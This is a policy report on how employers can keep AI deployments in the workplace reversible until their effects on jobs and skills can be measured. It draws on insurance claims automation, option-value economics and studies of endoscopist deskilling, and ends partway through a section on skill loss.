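# Keeping workplace AI deployment reversible until its labor effects can be measured

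## What it means for a deployment to be reversible

A deployment of AI is reversible if the organisation could end it and return the work to people within a stated time and cost and at a stated quality. Employers and governments often bring AI into a workplace before they know how it will affect jobs, hiring, pay and skills. Reversibility lets them change course if the results are bad. Reversing a deployment takes staff, working procedures and suitable contracts as well as an off switch, and an organisation can lose all of these even while its AI system works properly.

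The claims operation at Travelers, a large US insurer, illustrates what reversing a deployment would involve. In January 2026 Travelers introduced an AI voice agent that takes the first report of car damage by phone. According to OpenAI (2026), which supplies the underlying models, the agent expanded from eight states to the whole country within two months, and 85–90% of the customers who use it complete their filing with it. The trade magazine Carrier Management (2026) reported in January that the claims call-center staff had already shrunk by a third and that Travelers would merge four call centers into two within the year. More than half of all claims qualified for fully automatic processing, and customers accepted it about two-thirds of the time, so at least a third of claims were already processed automatically.

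Travelers presents the agent as a success, but if it had to hand this work back to people, it would need enough trained staff to take the calls, supervisors who know how the manual process ran, software that lets a person open a claim, and a supplier contract it could leave. It still has some of this. In a February press release, Travelers (2026) promised that callers could reach a live specialist at any point and said it was retraining call-center employees for other roles. Whether the specialists could take every call depends on how many remain and how fast Travelers could recall or replace the rest.

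### Three numbers

A claim that a deployment is reversible is testable only if it includes three numbers: the level of service the organisation would restore, the cost of restoring it, and the time to revert, meaning how long it would take to reach that level without the AI system.

The level of service is the easiest of these to leave vague. Travelers handled 1.5 million claims in 2025, or about 4,100 a day, but a catastrophe can bring in more than 100,000 within days, which is more than it ordinarily handles in three weeks. The company aims to close 90% of catastrophe claims within 30 days. With two weeks' preparation, a claims office might be able to handle an ordinary week by hand, but it might need a year's preparation to meet a goal like that after a hurricane. The numbers also depend on one another, since overtime and contractors shorten the time to revert but raise the cost, so an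 organisation has to set all three together.

The protocol in *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI lab of the bank Santander, comes close to this definition. It scores a job before anyone automates it, using inputs that include whether a manual fallback exists, how much downtime the business can tolerate, and what it would cost to bring human oversight back. It then combines the answers into weighted sums, which loses some of the information. Recovery makes up 35% of the resilience score and a job fails the resilience test only at 0.70, so the worst possible recovery rating takes a job only halfway to failing. In one of the paper's examples, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores about 0.61 and passes. A British version of the role is placed under human supervision, but because of its regulatory exposure. The weights reflect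 the lab's internal expert judgment, and another bank could choose others. Requiring a deployment to meet each of three separate limits avoids the problem.

### Four things an organisation can lose

By the time someone wants to withdraw an AI system, the organisation using it may have lost its staff or their skills, its procedures and training routes, and the suppliers, data and older systems that the human process relied on.

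Workers can lose skills even if they stay in their jobs. Unaided skill is how well a person does a task with the AI switched off, and skill erosion is the decline in that skill when practice stops or changes. Using AI does not always cause erosion. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which students' unassisted performance fell by 17% with one design of an AI tool but did not fall with another design that used the same model.

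An office can lose staff without dismissing anyone. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, counts 365,300 people in these occupations in 2024. It projects about 21,600 openings a year, roughly 6% of that total, all to replace workers who change occupation or leave the labor force. At that average rate, an office that stopped replacing leavers would lose about a sixth of its adjusters in three years, and more if others moved to rival insurers.

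The training route is harder to see because it consists of ordinary work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, beginners in claims start on small cases under an experienced colleague and move up to larger ones. Insurers automate small, routine cases most readily. *The Adjuster's Year Ahead* (2026), an opinion piece in Claims Journal, argues that automation has left the adjuster's job in place but removed the path into it. A few months earlier, a practitioner in Claims Journal's *What's Happening in The Claims Profession?* (2025) said she could not see how newcomers would learn enough to replace the people now retiring once AI does the lower-level work.

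Outside the workforce, a former contractor may have gone out of business, the old claims software may no longer be supported, and other systems may have come to depend on the AI's output. These changes produce lock-in, where leaving a system costs more than staying, even if the organisation would not choose that system if it were starting over.

Switching off the software restores none of the four. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) calls what remains after withdrawal "AI debris", which includes lost expertise, workflows that still follow the AI's categories, and records where its past outputs are stored as facts. His argument is mostly conceptual. One of his two cases is the experimental hiring tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017 and then dropped, and he acknowledges that no verified account shows how it changed recruiters' habits. It is easier to confirm that an organisation has withdrawn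 a system than to find out what condition the organisation is in afterwards. Output figures also give little warning beforehand. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that a firm can maintain its throughput while losing the people who could diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

### Who gets the job back

A company has reversed a deployment once people, not necessarily the same ones, are doing the work again at the stated level of service. An adjuster who lost a job in 2026 may find in 2028 that it has reopened in another city, at lower pay, or with a contractor already in it. By then the adjuster may have retired or changed occupation. A graduate whom the company would have hired in 2026 if it had not automated will not be on any recall list, because the graduate never held a job there.

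Frimpong's better-documented case shows that an institution's reversal can leave many of the people it harmed without redress. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the agency had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments. These families were claimants, not employees, so the case is only an analogy, but a dismissed worker can similarly still bear the loss after the employer withdraws the system. An employer who wants a reversal to include the original workers has to promise that separately, for instance through a right of recall at their former pay and seniority. The section on carrying out a reversal covers what has happened when companies rehired.

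### Why labor effects appear late

Labor effects are the changes in employment, hiring, pay, hours, tasks, skills and job quality that a deployment causes. They tend to appear later than effects on output. Software logs a completed call immediately, so OpenAI could publish a completion rate less than five months after the Travelers launch. Staffing changes more slowly, through budgets, resignations and vacancies, and some changes are never recorded. S&P Global (2025) quotes a Federal Reserve survey of business conditions in which a few firms reported that AI had replaced entry-level positions or had made existing workers productive enough to curb new hiring. Curbed hiring leaves no event to record, because nobody loses a job and the vacancy never opens. Effects on skills take even longer to appear. If a firm doesn't hire a cohort of juniors, the resulting shortage of senior adjusters appears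 only after the years it would have taken to train them.

Once employment changes, someone still has to work out how much of the change AI caused. *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that US postings for junior claims adjusters have fallen by close to 50% since early 2024, against 15% for entry-level jobs overall, while senior postings remain about 80% above their 2017 level. Employment in the claims adjusting industry fell by about 21% in the year to May 2026. This pattern would fit AI taking over routine junior work, but other evidence complicates that explanation. Claims Journal (2026) puts adjuster employment in the underlying payroll data at 65,700 in September 2023, less than a fifth of the number that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts in the wider occupation, so the 21% fall may be poor evidence about adjusters elsewhere. Among insurers,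 49% expect to add staff over the next year and 11% expect to cut staff. Claims Journal's *State Farm Says It's Adding 3,000 More Jobs in Claims Next Year* (2026) reports that the company plans to add about 3,000 claims employees from 2027, an increase of 10%. Floods and fires also affect the demand for adjusters.

Separating these influences takes time and requires a comparison with workers the deployment has not yet reached. The measurement lag is the time between a deployment and the first reliable estimate of its labor effects.

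### Collingridge's dilemma and the two clocks

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his description of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, which its makers could have altered easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, the car was hard to change because too many other technologies depended on it.

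Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, and Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out his test for them: people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and can then undo its costs quickly and cheaply too. Applied to a workplace, the test becomes a comparison of two clocks, both of which start when the AI system goes live. One is the measurement lag. The other is the time until reverting becomes impractical, meaning the moment when the time to revert or its cost passes the limit that the organisation set at the outset. If M is the measurement lag, D the time the organisation needs to reach a decision, and W the time until reverting becomes impractical, then the organisation can still act on what it learns only if

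M + D < W.

In a hypothetical example, a claims office will accept a time to revert of at most six months. On the first day, it could revert in one month. Each further month of unfilled vacancies and lapsed practice adds half a month, so the office reaches its limit after ten months. If a reliable estimate of the labor effects takes eighteen months and a decision takes one more, the office will have its decision nine months too late. If the office kept enough people in practice to halve the rate of loss, it would reach the limit after twenty months and could still act with a month to spare. Real losses are less steady, because closing a call center or retiring the old software can use up most of the remaining time in one step.

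Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can estimate how much in its early days, because the costs of monitoring, errors and repair are as hard to foresee as the harms. This objection has less force for a single employer than for a society facing its first cars. An insurer that has run a claims office for decades knows what adjusters cost and how long it takes to train one, so it can estimate much of W in advance. It knows far less about how serious the labor effects will be, and therefore how much being able to reverse the deployment is worth. The gain from being able to change a decision after learning more is called option value, and the next section compares it with the cost. Croy concluded that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, without insisting on them everywhere.

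An organisation that tracks the second of these dates can still set its review too late. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues project their risk scores forward at a fixed yearly rate and schedule a new evaluation for when the decision would change. In their example, the score for regulatory exposure starts at 0.62 and rises by 0.05 a year, so it passes the limit of 0.70 after about nineteen months. The review falls in year three because they check the projected score only at one, three and five years.

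### What acts on each clock

An organisation has six main instruments for keeping M + D below W.

| Instrument | What it is | Effect on the clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A limited deployment with an end date, which informs a decision that the organisation has not yet taken | Starts the measurement while most of the work stays with people |
| Staged rollout | Deployment to successive groups, with a decision to go on, stop or go back between stages | Shortens the measurement lag by providing a comparison group, and preserves skills in the groups still waiting |
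| Retained human capacity | The people, practice and working procedures that an organisation keeps so that it can do the work without the AI | Lengthens the time until reverting becomes impractical |
| Contract terms | Rights to leave a supplier and recover data, or commitments to staff | Lengthen the time until reverting becomes impractical |
| Trigger | An indicator value, fixed in advance, at which the organisation must pause, review or reverse a deployment | Shortens the decision, and can respond to an early sign before a full estimate exists |
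| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a permission, rule or contract on a set date unless someone actively renews it | Forces a decision while reverting is still practical, if the date falls early enough |

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates Collingridge's argument that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. This limits what a pilot can show. A three-month trial in one office can measure call times well, but it will probably miss a change in hiring that would follow only if every office switched.

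Agreements with workers can slow the loss of capacity or delay the automation that causes it. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* describes a 2010 Deutsche Telekom agreement that protected the company's own staff by requiring that automation reduce subcontracting first. The brief also reports that the 2023 union contract at UPS bars, until 2028, new technologies that would eliminate significant parts of the workforce.

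Even an organisation that can reverse a deployment may have no reason of its own to do so, which is the problem that triggers and sunset clauses address. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives this formally for a firm that minimises costs. Once an AI agent is cheaper than a given worker after allowing for risk, the cheapest arrangement never returns the task to that worker, as long as the worker's costs stay fixed and switching costs are negligible. The result would change if the worker gained skills, the AI became riskier, or regulators imposed new constraints. Harm to workers enters the firm's calculation only if a rule, an agreement or a prior commitment makes it a cost to the firm. A firm may therefore measure its labor effects in time to revert and still not do so, unless it has bound itself beforehand.

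## Deciding whether keeping the way back is worth the cost

An insurer that keeps its adjusters in practice after an AI system takes over their work is paying for skills it may never need again, but it can then act on what it learns later. Economists have studied this tradeoff since the 1970s, first for wild land and then for factories, and their method applies to AI with little change.

### What option value measures

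Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, introduced the idea for environmental decisions in 1974. Someone who leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year, but clearing it can't be undone. If people will soon know more about what the forest is worth, clearing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. A standard cost-benefit analysis omits this loss because it compares average outcomes as if the whole plan had to be fixed today.

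Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that is considering a factory can build now, or wait a year and build only if the price of its product rises. Building now ends that choice, and Dixit and Pindyck count the lost choice as part of the factory's cost. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two approaches are formally equivalent. Both lead to

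option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where A and B are the future payoffs of two courses of action and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average payoff for someone who learns the outcome and then picks the better course. The second is the payoff for someone who must pick now. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it, and it is zero if the same course is best whatever happens.

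*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, describes a forest whose preservation turns out to be worth either 320 or 60, while waiting a period and then farming the land is worth 140. An owner who waits can preserve the forest if it is worth 320, and otherwise farm the land for 140 instead of ending up with 60. The chapter adds that waiting gains nothing if it does not resolve the uncertainty. It reports few estimates of how large option value is in practice, and they differ. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning came to more than 75% of what respondents would pay for cleaner water.

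An employer considering AI can commit to it, wait, or deploy it immediately and pay to keep the deployment reversible.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer plans to run an AI system for ten years. The system does $10 million more good than harm each year with probability 0.7, and $15 million more harm than good each year with probability 0.3. Both figures include effects on workers as well as on profits. The insurer learns which case it is in after T years, which includes the measurement lag and the time it takes to decide. Until then it spends c million dollars a year on staying ready to revert, and if it reverts, it pays R million dollars once. For simplicity, money in year ten counts as much as money today.

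Without a way back, the deployment is worth 10 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15) = 25. With one, the insurer can avoid the yearly loss of 15 for the remaining 10 − T years if the bad case occurs, which is an expected saving of 4.5 for each of those years. After subtracting the costs, the way back is worth

4.5(10 − T) − cT − 0.3R.

With T = 2, c = 4 and R = 20, this comes to 36 − 8 − 6 = 22, which raises the value of the deployment from 25 to 47. The option value formula gives the same answer. After two years, continuing is worth either 80 or −120, and reverting is worth −20. An insurer gets 50 on average if it chooses after learning which value applies, compared with 20 if it chooses beforehand. The option value is therefore 30, and subtracting 8 for readiness leaves 22.

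| Value of the way back when R = 20 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 6 | Reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 32.5 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 6.0 years |
| c = 4 | 30.5 | 22 | 5 | −12 | 4.6 years |
| c = 8 | 26.5 | 14 | −11 | −36 | 3.1 years |

When readiness costs 4 a year, each year of delay in measurement lowers the value of keeping the way back by 8.5, and that value reaches zero at a delay of about 4.6 years. With longer delays, the insurer does better to deploy without a way back, even though the harm is as likely and as large as before. An insurer may therefore gain more from faster measurement than from cheaper readiness. At T = 2 and c = 4, learning the answer a year sooner adds 8.5, while halving the cost of readiness adds only 4.

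Keeping a way back can be worth the cost even when harm is unlikely. If the insurer learns the truth after two years, the way back is worth its cost as long as the probability of the bad case is above 8%. If learning the truth takes four years, that probability must be above 23%. A way back can also make a deployment acceptable that a careful insurer would otherwise refuse. If the good and bad cases were equally likely, deploying without a way back would lose 25 on average, whereas deploying with one (at T = 2) would gain 17.

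### Learning by waiting or by using

The example assumes that the insurer must deploy to learn. Economists who study the pace of AI adoption disagree about this, so their advice differs.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to do serious damage, which in their account could include mass unemployment, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. They assume that society learns simply as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt once

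extra output now > μλη × (discounted loss if the disaster comes),

where μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the harm would then appear, and η is the probability that the sector would be stuck with it. Adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. In their numerical example it takes about 40 years to complete if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

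Those decades depend heavily on the inputs, so an insurer cannot use them to set its own timetable. The faster growth rate of 3.8% is just below the 4% discount rate, so damage in the distant future weighs almost as much as damage today. In the most exposed sector, the right-hand side of the condition starts at about 1.7 times a year's output in the slower case and about 10 times in the faster one. The starting probability of disaster, 20%, is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

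The condition does show what reversibility is worth. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and the right-hand side would disappear, so each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, adoption should still be gradual, but faster progress no longer slows it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach society about the risks, but they leave that case to later work.

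*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this case over two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the chance rises from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if harmful, also causes damage of 25, which matches the insurer's good and bad years. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 50% expects to lose 2.5 by adopting fully in the first period. But the planner then continues only if the technology proves safe, which is worth 5 on average in the second period if the planner does not discount. Adopting in order to learn is therefore worthwhile, and with these numbers it remains so up to a 57% chance of harm.

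The table below compares his results for first-period adoption with a world in which nobody can learn anything. An optimist is a planner who would adopt based on current beliefs, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
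| With time, without using it | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

For the insurer, the value of waiting depends on the type of learning. Deploying now with a way back is worth 47. If the truth will emerge in two years whether or not the insurer deploys, waiting for it is worth 56, or 9 more, because the insurer pays nothing for readiness and never has to revert. If the truth emerges only through use, waiting two years and then starting the same reversible deployment is worth 33, or 14 less than deploying now.

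Labor effects fall mostly on Gans's side of this divide. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists worker replacement among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. But his model also assumes that full adoption gives the clearest signal, which is doubtful for labor effects because no comparison group remains once every office uses the system. Suppose instead that the insurer runs a pilot in a tenth of its business, at a tenth of the cost of reversal, and learns the truth in two years. The plan is worth 55.9, almost as much as learning for free, because most staff still do the work by hand. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in development. His argument for wider use still holds for effects that appear only at scale, since pilots miss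 them.

### Giving displaced workers time

In two other models, a slower pace is better even when everyone knows what the technology will do, because workers take years to move to new jobs.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, assume that a new technology undercuts wages in some jobs, and that workers leave those jobs slowly and steadily and have no insurance against the loss. They fit the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States, where about 2.7% of the affected workers moved out each year and incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 before recovering. The best policy in the model is a 7.5–10% tax on automation for the first decade, which the government then phases out. This policy eliminates the affected workers' losses. Yet they find no gain from slowing technical progress itself, because slower progress makes the whole economy less productive, while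 a tax mostly redistributes. Aid that reached only the displaced workers would remove the case for the tax, but they doubt that governments can deliver it, because it is costly to distinguish people who lost work to technology from people who lost it for other reasons.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, add that displaced workers can borrow only a little to get through the bad years. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, so automation is inefficiently fast even if equality is given no weight. The optimal tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% and fades to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80% in welfare, other workers lose 0.19%, later generations lose 0.08%, and society as a whole gains 0.20%. The efficiency case for the tax would no longer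 hold if transfers fully relieved the borrowing problem. Giving the affected workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost the government about $20,000 per worker on average.

The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because both fit their models to the same estimates of how routine workers' wages changed after about 1980. Both also assume that displaced workers can move into other jobs. AI that reached most office occupations at once would leave fewer jobs to move into, and workers might not move at the same rates as in the past.

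Neither paper gives a reason to keep a way back. If an insurer already knows that its adjusters will need five years to find comparable work, it can slow the rollout or pay them, and it gains nothing from being able to revert. Paying them also lowers the value of reversibility. If severance and retraining cut the loss in the insurer's bad case from 15 a year to 5, the way back at T = 2 is worth 12 − 8 − 6 = −2. Gans similarly finds that, when learning comes from use and adoption is reversible, a government that does more to soften the harm gains less from learning about it early.

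### Who has a reason to pay

The insurer in the example counts its workers' losses as its own, which real companies rarely do. If the yearly loss of 15 in the bad case consisted of a gain of 5 for the company and a loss of 20 for its workers, the company would keep the system in either case. Staying ready to reverse the deployment would cost the company 8 over two years and return nothing to it, although society as a whole would gain 22 from that readiness.

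Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, derives a related gap for skills. In his model, people keep the ability to handle unfamiliar problems by practising diagnosis and experiment, and AI that supplies finished answers removes the practice. Users and society both want to maximise

current benefit of AI + β × future value of the remaining ability,

but users apply a smaller β. They gain the speed today, while other firms and later cohorts share in the value of mentors and of people who can diagnose a new fault. Users therefore adopt more AI than is best for society. The size of the gap is unknown, since he chose the weights in his illustration (0.035 for users and 0.58 for society) to show the mechanism and did not estimate them. The result reverses if AI prompts people to explore more, for instance by asking for their own diagnosis before it shows an answer.

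His model also gives a reason to doubt the worked example's assumption that R is fixed. In the model, once ability drops below a certain level, it keeps falling even after people stop using the AI, and only deliberate retraining restores it. If the cost of reversal grew by 10 for every year of use, it would still be 20 after two years, but the way back would lose its value after 3.9 years instead of 4.6. The next section covers the evidence on how fast skills decline.

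Legal liability can make a company count such losses, and in another paper Gans argues that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. It does little here, however, because an employer that lawfully stops hiring juniors usually owes them no damages.

### The case for deploying fast

The case against paying for reversibility rests on the cost of delay and idle capacity. In the insurer's good case, which is also the more likely one, each year without the AI system forgoes $10 million of benefit, part of which would have gone to customers as faster payment after an accident. The insurer also never recovers what it spends on readiness in that case. For the whole economy, Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) argues that higher productivity makes higher living standards possible, and that taxes meant to slow displacement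 try to "hold back the tide". A reversible deployment avoids most of the forgone output because the AI starts work on the first day, but the insurer still pays $4 million a year for readiness, two-fifths of the good-case benefit, until the results are in.

An organisation that is ready to revert may revert a good deployment by mistake. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) points to evidence that AI adoption can lower productivity before raising it, because firms have to reorganise work and retrain people. An early review could mistake this dip for failure. For the insurer, reverting a good deployment after two years gives up 80 and costs a further 20. Doing this to 31% of good deployments would wipe out the whole value of keeping the way back. A threshold that is too sensitive can therefore do as much damage as slow measurement.

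Competition adds pressure. In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* uses a stricter measure and finds that adoption has more than quadrupled since 2022, but from only 5%. These figures show that rivals are adopting AI, but not that a firm loses customers by keeping a way back. Such a firm adopts AI as early as its rivals do, and its disadvantage is the cost of staying ready to reverse the deployment. Where margins are thin, one company may still be unable to bear that cost alone, which is a reason for an industry-wide rule or agreement.

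A more serious difficulty is that AI keeps improving. Suppose the insurer's bad case starts with a loss of 15 in the first year, but the result improves by 3 each year as the system gets better. Years three to ten then add up to a net gain of 12. Reverting would cost 20, so the insurer would keep the system, and the money it spent on staying ready to revert would be wasted. Manual skills also lose value as the gap between people and the AI widens. Whether this argument succeeds depends on what causes the harm. If the AI handles claims badly, a better model may fix the problem within a year or two. If it handles them well and the harm consists of lost jobs and juniors who never learn the trade, a better model will probably make the harm worse. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with capability, which is why they favour slower adoption when progress is fast.

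Delay can also be hard to undo. The OECD chapter notes that in climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but waiting allows warming that can no longer be prevented. A company that adopts AI late also reorganises late, and customers who have left may not return. Rules can also outlast their reasons, and *Radical Optionality* warns that governments that act too early risk locking in poorly designed ones. Even the prospect of a rule can have an effect. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. These are reasons to give restrictions an end date and to prefer reversible deployment to a ban. But an employer that waits too long and lets its last experienced adjusters leave has made a choice that is just as hard to undo.

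### When each side is right

The dispute comes down to quantities that an employer can estimate, some of them well and others roughly. If p is the probability of the bad case, L the yearly loss in it and H the planned life of the system in years, the way back is worth its cost when

pL(H − T) > cT + pR.

An organisation should pay to keep the way back if it expects a usable answer about labour effects early in the system's life, if the harm would last or grow as the AI improves, and if keeping a modest number of people practised at the work is enough to keep R low. Claims work could meet these conditions, because an insurer needs experienced staff for complex losses anyway and could have them take some routine calls. L has to include harm to workers. Where the employer does not bear that harm, someone else has to require it to stay ready to reverse the deployment, or pay for that readiness.

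Fast deployment without a way back is the better choice if the likely harm is small, if the employer or the state can compensate for it for less than it costs to stay ready to reverse, or if the next version of the system would remove the harm. It is also better if deployment is worthwhile on current beliefs and the labor effects would be measured too late to act on. In that last case, the organisation can shorten T or run a smaller trial before it gives up on reversibility. Which situation an employer faces depends most on T, and so on how long the labor effects take to measure. The section on indicators and triggers examines this.

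## How fast people lose skills they stop practising

An insurer that goes back to manual claims handling will pay more if its adjusters have forgotten how to settle a claim. The extra cost depends on how quickly people lose unaided skill while an AI does the work, and how quickly they regain it once they start doing the work again. Researchers have started to measure the loss, mostly in medicine, but know much less about the recovery.

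### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals can judge these doctors, called endoscopists, by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

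*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided examinations from before and after four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. They installed it between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the date determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

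The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. In the three months or so before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, working with the AI off, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

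These doctors probably hadn't forgotten anything. In the later period they performed 734 examinations with the AI and 648 without it, so they were still practising unaided almost half the time. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to decision support become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when an AI was also detecting polyps. If attention is the cause, an organisation that withdrew the system might regain its old performance within weeks, without the retraining that lost ability would require.

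### Other explanations for the fall

At almost the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more patients from the waiting list who had been referred for other reasons. The number of examinations that qualified for the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the doctors may have worked faster. The adjustment for age used only two bands, under 60 and over, and the reason for the referral was unknown for more than a third of patients. In her critique *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks some differences between the two groups of patients probably remain. She also points out that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

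The doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of their AI-assisted examinations, which is a further reason for caution. In a separate trial, the same device raised detection by about 20%, and the same gain would have lifted the Polish rate from 28.4% to about 34%. A change in the patients would have lowered detection both with and without the AI, but so would a decline in the doctors' own searching that the AI only partly made up for. The study's data do not show which occurred.

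The fall was also uneven. Among the 14 male endoscopists, detection fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. Among the five women it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the adenoma cases missing from the later period. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers lose the most from exposure to AI. But people who score unusually well in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why the centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest.

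The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.06 in both periods), and eight cancers compared with six, so the decline was in less dangerous growths. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that endoscopists who can count on an AI to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if the institution does not preserve the skills it would need when the AI is absent or wrong. An organisation that plans to be able to go back to working without AI needs those skills. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials that could establish whether the effect is real.

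Even as a hypothesis, the result matters for employers who measure what an AI system adds. In the months after the installation, the Polish doctors did 2.9 points better with the AI than without it, but 3.1 points worse with it than they had done before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already worsened the control group's work. Zhou considers that hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each control group had used AI. An employer that compares the same staff's work on days with and without AI could also overstate the benefit, unless it records their unaided performance before the rollout.

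### Longer studies, and one that removed the AI

A study at a hospital in Yokohama followed endoscopists for much longer and found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, covers 2021 to 2023, when the hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The study followed 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change there.

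Doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and every doctor in the study had some exposure to it, so nobody knows how they would have developed without it. The matching of patients is also open to question. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that the AI distracts them with trivial growths. The Okumura group's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. It argues that the tumours, which averaged 2 cm across, were too large for the AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. That explanation also weakens the finding about skill, because the patients may have differed in their adenomas too.

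The study closest to an actual reversal comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase, and together they performed 5,013. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

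| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors, more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors, 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

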